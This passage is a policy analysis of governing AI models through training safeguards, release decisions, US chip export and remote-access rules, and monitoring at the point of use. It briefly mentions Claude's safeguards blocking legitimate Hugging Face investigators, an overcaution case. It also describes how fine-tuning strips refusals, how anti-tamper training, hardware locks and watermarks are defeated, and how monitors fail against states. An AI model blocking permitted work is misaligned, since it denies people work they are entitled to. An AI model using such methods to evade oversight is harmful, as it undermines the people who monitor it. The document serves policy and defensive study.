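A developer's duties bind only the developer, but some measures it takes during training stay in every copy of the model. The laws above generally let the developer choose these measures. The value of the measures depends on whether they survive further training and whether a student model inherits them.

**Filtering the training data.** A developer can remove dangerous material before pretraining so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them without text related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, while safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within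 a few dozen steps. Filtering did no visible damage to the models' other abilities.

This is the best result so far for an open-weight safeguard, but the attack was small. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about seven hours on one chip at 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A state could use far more compute if it had enough suitable text. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so an attacker with a good search tool can replace some of what the filter removed.

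Later tests gave mixed results. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that filtering had reduced a model's accuracy above random guessing by 33% on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Black and colleagues (2025) tested Evo 2, a DNA model trained without data on viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Fine-tuning it on sequences from 110 human-infecting viruses restored some of the missing ability, including on viruses it had not seen. The recovered ability was weak on one important test, identifying mutations that help the Covid virus escape immunity.

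Filtering suits biology better than hacking. A model learns to attack software largely from ordinary programming, which no developer would remove.

**Training against tampering.** In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR, a method in which the developer repeatedly simulates, during training, an attacker who fine-tunes the model to restore a dangerous ability, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack makes less progress. They reported that the safeguards lasted through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and a similar method and found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random ordering of the data, could defeat the safeguards. An attacker who has the weights can try any number of attacks, including ones the developer did not think to train against.

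**Tying weights to approved hardware.** A developer can encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to chips that prove their identity. Nvidia's H100 supports part of this. Each chip has a secret key, installed at the factory, which it uses to sign a statement identifying itself and the software it is running. If the statement passes a check, the key server sends the decryption key. The weights stay encrypted everywhere outside the protected part of the machine.

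The lock controls where people can run or fine-tune the model, so it does not need to survive fine-tuning as refusals do. But one successful extraction produces an ordinary file that can run on any suitable hardware. In October 2025, TEE.fail extracted keys from protected Intel and AMD processors using equipment costing less than $1,000, and showed that the attack could also undermine the checks on Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a hostile operator has. The lock is also incompatible with publishing weights for anyone to use, and it does not prevent distillation, because the model's answers leave the machine as plain text.

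**Fingerprints.** A fingerprint lets a developer or regulator recognise a model derived from another, but it does not prevent anyone from using the model. Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models to give a particular answer to a secret prompt, and the models usually still gave that answer after further fine-tuning. HuRef, a method from Zeng and colleagues, needs no special training. It compares the direction of two models' weights, which hardly changes during fine-tuning, and corrects for attempts to disguise a copy by rearranging the network. HuRef requires access to the suspect model's weights, whereas a secret prompt can be tested through an ordinary interface.

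A student pretrained from scratch has different weights from its teacher, so comparing their weights doesn't reveal the distillation, but a watermark in the teacher's text can. The teacher slightly favours certain words in a pattern that only its owner knows, and a student trained on the text picks up the same preference. Sander and colleagues (2024) could detect this preference in an open-weight student even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. Pan and colleagues (2025) found that a distiller can remove the inherited pattern, for example by having another model paraphrase the text before training.

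| Measure | After fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Lasts through small attacks | The student cannot learn the missing facts from the teacher, but may have them from its own pretraining |
| Training against tampering | Often fails when the attack changes | Lost unless the student's training text includes refusals |
| Hardware lock | Holds until someone extracts the weights | No effect |
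| Fingerprint in the weights | Usually lasts | Lost if the student started from other weights |
| Watermark in the text | Not its purpose | Lasts unless the distiller paraphrases the text |

The effect of distillation depends partly on whether a safeguard hides an ability or the ability is absent. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) took models that had been trained to act as if they lacked some knowledge, and trained new, randomly initialised students on their outputs. The original models regained the knowledge after a little fine-tuning. Restoring it in the students was much harder, because they had copied the ignorant behaviour but not the hidden knowledge. A developer can use this method to make its own model safer before release, but an outside distiller gains nothing from it and can start from a base model that has the knowledge.

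### The decision to release

A developer has the most control over a model just before release. It can still retrain the model, delay its release, sell access without publishing the weights, or keep it inside the company. If the developer publishes the weights, the only protections left are those it has already built in.

California and New York both define deployment to include making a model available for "use, modification, copying", which covers publishing its weights. A developer above the threshold must publish its report before or when it deploys the model. A large developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. Neither state can refuse permission to deploy. The first version of New York's law prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that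 prohibition. A company can now lawfully release a dangerous model if it describes the risk honestly and follows its own plan.

The EU has stronger powers. Developers of models with systemic risk must reduce that risk, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Withdrawal works for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but for published weights the Commission would have to intervene before release. It at least learns of upcoming models through the two-week notification.

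The evaluation before release also has to match the kind of release. Testing the finished model is reasonable if customers will use it through an interface, where the developer can watch for problems and change the safeguards. If the developer will publish the weights, it should test what an attacker could turn the model into. OpenAI did this before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "high" risk level, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

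Such a test covers only the attacks known at the time, and attackers can later use better methods and more inference. To allow for this, developers can require a wide safety margin for published weights. They can also offer the model as a service first, as Mistral did for three weeks with Large 4, and publish the weights only if they find nothing alarming.

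## Controls on the chips that run models

Once a model's weights are public, no government controls who holds them, but every holder still needs chips to run the model. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it also restricted remote access, which usually means renting chips in someone else's data centre.

Both kinds of control rely mainly on total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. TPP is a fair measure of a chip's value for training, which needs a great deal of arithmetic, but a poorer one for inference, because much of the time it takes to generate an answer is spent loading weights from memory.

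### From the H20 to the H200

The 2022 controls applied to chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links. Slow links hamper a training run on thousands of chips but matter much less to a server answering requests. In October 2023 the US government dropped the link-speed criterion and set limits based on total processing performance (TPP) and performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below the new limits.

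| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Minimum chips for a trillion parameters at 8 bits | 11 | 13 | 8 |

A developer would need almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100 in training. But the H20 can read weights about a fifth faster than the H100, so it can generate answers faster when memory speed is the limit. It is much slower at processing long prompts.

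The American government reversed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip within months. In April 2025 it required a licence to sell the H20, or any chip with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth, to China. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

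On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its licensing policy to review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, according to its *News and Updates* (2026). Applicants must show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also caps shipments to China at half the volume shipped to American customers and requires checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

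The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The bandwidth limit partly addresses inference, but the H200 falls below both limits and is as fast at arithmetic as the H100. The H20 let Chinese companies run models well but made training expensive, whereas the H200 is good for both. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that the sales will help China develop better frontier models and make the controls harder to enforce.

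In late February 2026 Nvidia reported that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let them in. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify under the January policy, although some have reached Chinese users. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that B300s were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom.

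### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could often rent them in neighbouring countries. BIS responded with the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export or re-export a covered chip, or to transfer it within a foreign country, if the supplier knows the chip is going to a data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

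Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips concerned. National Law Review (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s would exceed 12 million. The Chinese developer that rented about 300 servers in Malaysia in 2025 would probably have far exceeded that threshold. If each server held eight H100s, the total was 38 million. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

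Data centres count together if they share resources and workloads as one system, even if in different places. BIS will review applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

A chip supplier must find out whom the data centre serves as well as who is buying the chips. It must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before proceeding.

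National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the duty continues after delivery, so a data centre needs authorisation if it later starts using its chips to give covered companies access above the threshold. Data centres already doing this have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise, they risk restrictions on future chip supplies.

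The rule separately requires a licence for any covered chip sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever its intended use, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom. That exemption does not apply to the 12-million-TPP control, which also covers American companies' data centres abroad. A similar licence requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations.

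According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations if a country tolerates evasion. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

Chips that covered companies use only for commercial recommender systems are exempt if the arrangement is reported to BIS. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to rank or suggest products and content. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

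The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. Under this rule, a Chinese company that rents American chips in Malaysia may therefore face a restriction that it would not face in Texas.

### Training and inference under one limit

The rule's main test is how much computing power a covered company can use, not what the company does with it. A Chinese developer that rents 1,000 H100s is above the threshold whether it uses them to train models or to answer customers' questions. The recommender exemption depends on a system's purpose and would cover both its training and its operation.

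BIS's explanation of the rule extends the licence requirement to a data centre whose customer is not itself covered but is training models for a covered company or "providing SI models to" one (quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Jones Day reads the rule the same way in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), saying that remote access used to train or supply models for covered companies can require a licence.

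Earlier American policy was more lenient towards inference. BIS warned specifically about chips used "for training AI models" that might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The Diffusion Rule barred approved data centres from training the most advanced models for customers outside a list of trusted countries, but a condition reproduced by CustomsMobile expressly allowed them to offer models through an API and to rent out chips for inference.

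The new wording leaves a difficult case unresolved. Suppose a Singaporean company runs an open-weight model on 1,000 rented H100s and sells answers to businesses in Shanghai. If "providing models" includes selling answers, the data centre may need a licence. If it means only handing over the model, the need for a licence depends on whether selling answers gives the Shanghai businesses access to the chips' computing power.

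Whether the rule applies can also depend more on where a developer is headquartered than on the model or its users. Moonshot AI would be covered if it rented chips in Frankfurt to serve Kimi K3 to Germans. A German cloud company that downloaded the same weights and served the same people would probably not be covered, unless it was acting for Moonshot. The rule therefore gives Chinese developers a reason to publish their weights and let foreign companies run them, though the developers would earn less from the service.

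### Forty-six copies below the threshold

A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter needs about 16 H100s to run with room for users' conversations, so 750 H100s could hold 46 copies. With 500 conversations per copy, they could serve 23,000 people at once. Renting the chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $20 million a year.

The same chips would also make a modest training cluster. At 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, the speed used in the earlier examples, they would take about ten months to match the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro and eight and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

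| Use | H100s needed | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of a trillion-parameter model | 16 | 0.02 |
| 46 copies | 736 | 0.97 |
| 10²⁶ operations of training in 100 days | about 23,000 | 30 |
| A million conversations at once | 32,000 | 42 |

The threshold thus restrains a company that wants to train a leading model or serve a mass market, but not a user who needs to run only one copy of a model, such as a criminal group that wants to attack software.

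Lowering the threshold would not easily solve this. BIS would have to reduce it almost fiftyfold, to about 250,000 TPP, to cover a single copy. Suppliers would then have to investigate every foreign data centre with a customer that might rent two servers, and most of those customers would be ordinary businesses. The lower threshold would still not affect people who run smaller models on their own hardware.

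BIS's reading of an older rule narrows the gap somewhat. Since 2023, American export rules have required a licence to supply advanced chips "for" a company with headquarters in China. BIS now interprets this to include supplying a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half the computing power. That test has no minimum size, so a small data centre built for one Chinese customer could need a licence. But the same customer could rent the same number of chips in a large data centre with many other clients without meeting either test.

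The threshold also constrains some training less than the table suggests. SK Telecom's 512 B200s come to 18.4 million TPP, about 1.5 times the threshold. A covered company with 333 B200s would stay below the threshold and could do the training SK Telecom planned for 70 days in about 108 days. It could fine-tune or distil an existing model much faster.

TPP also doesn't measure memory, which varies widely between chips. For each chip type, the combined memory below is the total an operator would have if it used as many of those chips as possible without exceeding 12 million TPP.

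| Chip | Chips below the threshold | Combined memory |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 757 | 61 TB |
| H200 | 757 | 107 TB |
| B200 | 333 | 60 TB |
| B300 | 222 | 60 TB |
| AMD MI325X | 573 | 147 TB |

An operator with MI325X chips could hold more than twice as many copies of a model as one with H100s. A rule designed for inference would have to count memory and bandwidth as well as computing power. It might also need to count the H20. Nvidia designed that chip to stay off the list of controlled chips, so it appears to add nothing to the total.

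The provision on linked data centres also works better for training than for inference, because separate copies of a model do not need to communicate. It may therefore be harder to apply to a company that serves users from several unconnected sites than to one that trains a model across linked sites.

### The dispute over legal authority

BIS had previously advised that neither renting out computing power nor using software remotely was an export. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over such services. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026. The bill had not become law by mid-November. WilmerHale argues that BIS's support for the bill suggests the agency thought it needed a change in the statute, and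 considers BIS's authority for parts of the new rule unclear.

BIS bases the rule on control of the hardware. Export law already covers transfers within a foreign country. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as such a transfer, even if the chip stays in the same rack.

This argument is strongest for new shipments, because governments have long refused to export goods that they know are intended for a prohibited use. It is weaker for a data centre that imported its chips lawfully years ago and is now only opening an account for a Chinese customer. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify the prohibition that would make existing data centres need a licence. The rule also says that "significant" access triggers this duty but does not define the word for that purpose, although BIS seems to mean more than 12 million TPP.

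BIS maintains that its interpretation of the 2023 rule has always been correct, and advises companies whose past rentals broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier data centres "contestable". The 2023 text did not expressly mention remote computing, and companies could reasonably have relied on BIS's advice that such services were outside its rules.

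The rule is also unusual because, according to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale sees the announcement as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule's origins may affect how readily BIS defends and enforces it, but they do not make it invalid. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold.

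### Expected effects in China

The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect, and existing services can continue until February. The clearest forecast concerns Moonshot AI, which rents much of its training compute overseas. According to the Reuters report in The Business Times, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. The forecast comes from unnamed sources, and Moonshot may emphasise the harm in the hope of getting a licence or a softer rule. But the forecast is plausible, because Moonshot cannot quickly replace a large cluster of Nvidia chips.

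One estimate is that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. If Chinese companies lost all of it, they would need a third more chips at home to replace it. That would take almost four months if China's supply grew as fast as the world's total computing power, 2.6-fold a year. It would probably take longer in practice because Huawei's output is limited. Developers with few chips in China would be harmed most.

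Those developers can soften the effect by first moving inference to Huawei chips in China, as DeepSeek already does for V4.1 Flash. Small groups of these chips can serve users, whereas a large training run needs thousands to work together reliably for months. A company could serve its customers with Huawei chips and reserve its remaining Nvidia chips for training. The remote-access rule may therefore slow the creation of new Chinese models more than the use of existing ones, even though it applies equally to both.

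Production limits this counterweight. Every Huawei chip used for inference is unavailable for training or reinforcement learning, and demand for inference is growing quickly. American controls could still make Chinese AI services slower, more expensive or less widely available, but they are unlikely to prevent a Chinese state agency or large company from running a few hundred copies of a model it considers important.

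Suppliers began adjusting before the rule appeared. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia told data centre operators in early November that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. That condition closely matches BIS's test of whether a Chinese company is a data centre's main user, but it would let a very large data centre rent far more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

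### Checking where a chip is

Governments could also build controls into the hardware. The most developed proposal is location verification, which would help them detect smuggled chips. A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable message, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore.

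Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Honest operators with poor connections may therefore fail a location check, and the system needs several servers and repeated measurements. It also depends on keeping the key inside the chip, since anyone who extracted it could answer the servers from somewhere else. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional location software for its customers.

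The Chip Security Act would require controlled chips to have location verification and exporters to report signs of diversion. Versions of the bill were before both chambers of Congress in March 2026, when the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) opposed it. SIA (2026) objected to a general requirement for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that it could reduce trust in American chips. The basic method, timing a signal, is not very speculative, so the objection applies more to the security of the keys and to any further mechanisms the law might require.

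Even a perfect location check would not enforce the remote-access rule, because a rented chip in Johor stays in Johor whoever is using it. Location verification could show a regulator that a data centre still has the chips it bought, but the regulator would need customer records to learn who was renting them.

### Telling training from inference

A regulator that wanted to restrict training but not inference would need to know which one the chips were running. The two usually produce different patterns of power use and network traffic. In pretraining, thousands of chips work at a steady, high load for weeks and exchange updates at regular intervals. An inference service receives requests from outside, its load varies with demand, and most of its traffic between chips stays within the small group that holds each copy of the model. Software can look for these patterns without reading users'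 prompts, but the 95% accuracy that Ansari reports may not hold for operators who deliberately alter them.

Reinforcement learning is a more basic difficulty because most of its computation is inference, which generates the model's attempts. Generating training text for a student model is also inference. As developers move more compute from pretraining to these methods, a classifier that recognises pretraining will detect less of the computation that improves models. Regulators could look for regular changes to the weights instead, but that would require much closer access to the operator's software.

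### Hardware limited to inference

Chipmakers could instead sell hardware that serves models well but is hard to combine for training. One way is to give a small group of chips fast links to each other and a slow connection to everything else. Suppose the 16 H100s holding one copy of a model can exchange only 100 megabits per second with the outside. Serving 500 conversations at 40 tokens per second each, with eight tokens of input for every token of output, needs about 6 megabits per second. Exchanging the 2 terabytes of updates for one training step would take 44 hours, so a normal pretraining run of 500,000 steps would take about 2,500 years. The limit would also slow theft of the weights, since copying a 1-terabyte file would take about 22 hours.

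The same group could still train a model small enough to fit on it. Sixteen H100s could distil R1's reasoning samples into a 32-billion-parameter student in about 29 hours. Training methods that exchange updates less often would weaken the limit further. Nvidia's A800 and H800 were an early, much milder version of this idea, and in 2023 the US government decided that slower links alone were not enough.

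Preventing training through the design of the chip itself is harder. Training and inference use mostly the same multiplications and additions, so blocking the operations needed for one would often break the other. A manufacturer could build a particular model's weights permanently into the circuits, leaving the chip unable to train anything. But the owner could not update the model or replace it with a better one, and few customers would accept that limit in a chip for general use.

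Ansari's 2026 taxonomy rates 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by readiness, on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. The mechanisms an international treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters that record how much computation a chip has done, are among the least mature. Governments can therefore start with location checks and existing data about power use, but would have to wait years for hardware that could reliably enforce a ban on training.

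New features would also do little about chips already sold. Some can receive software updates, but their owners can refuse them. If the world's combined arithmetic speed keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold before a new requirement will provide about 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two. The old chips would soon be less important for frontier training and mass deployment, but their falling share would matter much less to someone who needs only 16 of them to run one copy of a trillion-parameter model. The current stock, equivalent to about 20 million H100s, could hold 1.25 million such copies, and those chips will keep working for years.

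## Monitoring and rules at the point of use

Limits on chips do little to constrain a user who needs only 16 of them. But many such users send their requests to a company that runs the model for them, and that company can read or refuse the requests or close the account. How much anyone can monitor or stop a model's use depends on who runs it.

### Who can see and stop what

A developer may serve its own model, or a cloud company may host a model for somebody else. A deployer is a business, such as a bank with an automated assistant, that builds a product on a model. A local user runs downloaded weights on their own machine.

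| Who | What they can usually see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer serving its own model | Accounts, prompts and answers | Single answers, accounts or the whole service |
| Cloud company hosting a model | The customer, the chips and the hours used, and sometimes the text | The rental, and any requests it filters itself |
| Deployer | Its own users and their requests | Its users' access, and the tools the model may use |
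| Local user | Everything | Everything |

*CloakLM* (2026) explains that a developer that rents chips controls the software but not the physical servers. How much customer data the cloud company sees depends on the arrangement. Ansari reports that Google scans for suspected child abuse material in images that its cloud customers send to Claude, in addition to Anthropic's own filters. With confidential computing, the processor keeps a customer's data encrypted from the cloud company even while processing it. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) notes that the cloud company still controls how the protected machine is set up. The company therefore knows who rented the machine and for how long, but not what they asked. A law that made every host inspect prompts would rule out this protection.

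Only the local user sees what a local model is doing. Networks such as Petals and Bittensor create a similar problem, because they split the work on one request among many people's computers.

### Twenty mechanisms

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms for governing models in use. Six are for monitoring (recording what a system does), seven for verification (showing that those records are true) and seven for enforcement (restricting what the system can do).

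Providers can monitor use by linking each request to an identified account. If a provider notices someone using its model to break into a hospital's network, it can look up the account, read the earlier requests and give the police a name. But OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for only 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none, so police who ask after six weeks may find no record.

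Someone other than the account's owner may also be using it. Anthropic describes how hackers linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole companies' access keys for AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check on that account would have identified a victim of the hackers.

Verification matters most for AI agents, which call tools to do things like send an email or delete a file. Suppose an agent deletes a firm's customer records and the firm blames the model. Anthropic attaches a cryptographic signature to Claude's reasoning. When the firm's software sends the reasoning back for the next step, Anthropic can check that Claude wrote it and that nobody has changed it. Google also signs tool calls, and its Gemini 3 Pro model rejects a request if a required signature is missing. An altered record would fail the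 check. But an outsider cannot run the check without the provider, so a court would have to trust the provider's answer.

Output filters are an enforcement mechanism. If a user asks for help making a toxin and the model complies, a separate program can read the answer and block it before the user sees it. The four providers Ansari studied filter outputs differently. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, Anthropic enforces its own policy on its servers, OpenAI offers a free checking tool that customers choose whether to call, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm. A law that required only "output filtering" would therefore protect users differently depending on the service.

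### What the ratings are worth

Ansari rated each mechanism's readiness using published documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less depth, Amazon. Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms rely on technology already in commercial use. Two need perhaps two or three years of integration work, two need five to ten years of research, and one, measuring the energy used by each request, is speculative. A high rating means a major provider uses the underlying technology, but that technology may still fall short of what a regulator would need.

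Ansari then asked how well each mechanism would work against developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune a model, each at three levels of capability. The answers vary enormously:

| Adversary | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| User with a state's resources | 3 |
| State operating the model itself | 0 |

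Most of the mechanisms depend on an honest operator. A state that runs a model on its own servers can switch off the filters, falsify the logs and ignore the usage policy. Ansari rates 17 mechanisms inadequate against such a state and three partly effective: proof from protected hardware, signed tool calls and rate limits on requests. Ansari rates rate limits partly effective on the grounds that a state needs commercial platforms to reach commercial scale. This seems generous, because a state with copied weights and enough chips of its own doesn't need those platforms.

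Fine-tuning removes controls that are part of the model, such as its tendency to refuse. It does not remove a filter that runs separately on a provider's server, but someone who has downloaded the weights usually controls the server they run on and can leave the filter out.

The ratings are mainly one person's judgement. A second rater assessed the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five, and was one point more cautious on the other two, one of which was the signing of tool calls. A standard measure of agreement was 0.74 (substantial) when weighted to penalise large differences more and 0.53 (moderate) without the weighting, but seven mechanisms are a small sample. The check did not cover the ratings against adversaries. The finding about states is still fairly safe because it follows from who controls the servers and hardly depends on the exact scores.

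These mechanisms matter especially to countries with few AI data centres. Such a country can do little about how foreign companies train their models, but it can set conditions for companies that sell its residents access to them.

### Know-your-customer checks on rented compute

Banks have long had to verify who their customers are, mainly to detect money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips. The duty would start at roughly the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models were that large at the time. The cloud company would verify the customer's owners, directors and purpose, and report high-risk customers to the government.

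The cloud company could work out how much compute a customer used from the chip-hours it bills, without reading the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim preferred these checks to a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese companies, partly because the checks are easy to adjust. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, unlike a government, which cannot recall chips once they are exported.

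Banking also shows how reporting rules can fail. American banks largely neglected their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, but so did evasion, as customers split transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. This practice, called structuring, is now itself a crime.

Egan and Heim left inference out of their proposal, and the scheme would suit it poorly. A company training a large model contracts for thousands of chips over several months, whereas inference customers send many small requests, often generated by software. Each of Epoch AI's $1,000 attacks on Firefox, for example, would have taken at most about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is more than 16,000 times higher, and a threshold low enough to catch such an attack would also cover a great many ordinary businesses.

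Structuring is also easier with inference, because requests to a model do not depend on each other as the parts of a training run do. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests software designed to recognise training on each host even when the operator disguises it. Such software could help uncover a split training run, but not harmful inference, because dangerous and harmless requests use the chips in much the same way.

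The cloud company may not know the real user either. Its customer could be a business that resells a model to thousands of others, in which case the reseller would have to make the checks.

The United States has no single rule that covers all of this. The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs. The idea began as a response to Chinese and Russian hackers who rented American servers to hide their attacks, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*. Infrastructure companies wanted to rely on customers' own statements about their models (i2Coalition, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024). That would save them work, but customers could lie. In March 2025 the AGORA database still listed the Department of Commerce's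 *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as unfinished.

The checks now in force come from export controls. The January 2026 rule from BIS requires a company applying to ship H200-class chips to China to list remote users linked to eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The November rule on remote access makes suppliers ask foreign data centres whether they serve companies from China or other listed countries. Jones Day explains that even when a shipment needs no licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that some later uses would need one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says operators may also need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask. These rules aim to keep computing power from particular countries and are not designed to stop a British or American criminal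 with two rented servers.

### Trusted access

A provider can also offer the same model with different safeguards to different people. Anthropic did this on 9 November 2026, when it released one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available only to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply and are approved.

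The split exists because a hospital's security team and a criminal may ask the same question about the same software flaw. A filter that checks only the question has to block both requests or allow both. If the provider has already checked who is asking, it can help the security team. Such checks would also have given the investigators at Hugging Face who found Claude's safeguards blocking their work a way to get help.

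Cloud companies can add their own conditions. Ansari reports that Google requires customers to accept special terms before using Claude Mythos or Fable through its cloud. Google also keeps their prompts and the models' answers for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's own retention policy. A customer therefore has to read both companies' terms to learn who may see its requests.

The early evidence is encouraging but thin. Anthropic reviewed the misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and found only one case, of distillation, that involved its Fable or Mythos models. The rest involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic largely credits the safeguards for the absence of cybersecurity cases involving Fable or Mythos. But Fable had been on sale only since June, with an interruption, and attackers were evidently getting what they wanted from older models. The review also covers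 only the misuse that Anthropic detected.

Trusted access gives defenders a head start only until open-weight models reach the same cyber ability, which takes four to seven months by recent estimates.

### Privacy, small firms and the power of providers

People ask models about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles. Ansari points out that a rule requiring companies to monitor individual prompts would resemble communications surveillance more than financial reporting, and that it is unclear whether existing privacy laws would allow it. Logs kept for safety can also leak, and a government could use them to look for its critics. Monitoring a training run intrudes less on privacy because it covers one company's project.

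Compliance costs would burden small companies most. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, according to figures that Egan and Heim cite. They expected a much lighter burden for AI because their threshold would affect only a few customers of the largest cloud companies. That reasoning would not apply to inference, where small cloud companies serve many ordinary businesses. A start-up that builds on models from two providers already must handle two sets of filters, logs and usage rules.

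Rules at the point of use also give more power to the companies that enforce them. If a government relies on Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Amazon to approve users, those companies decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, and some applicants will be their competitors. Ansari notes that a business using a model through a cloud company may be unable to configure or appeal the cloud company's controls. Published criteria and an independent appeals process would reduce this problem, though they would slow approvals.

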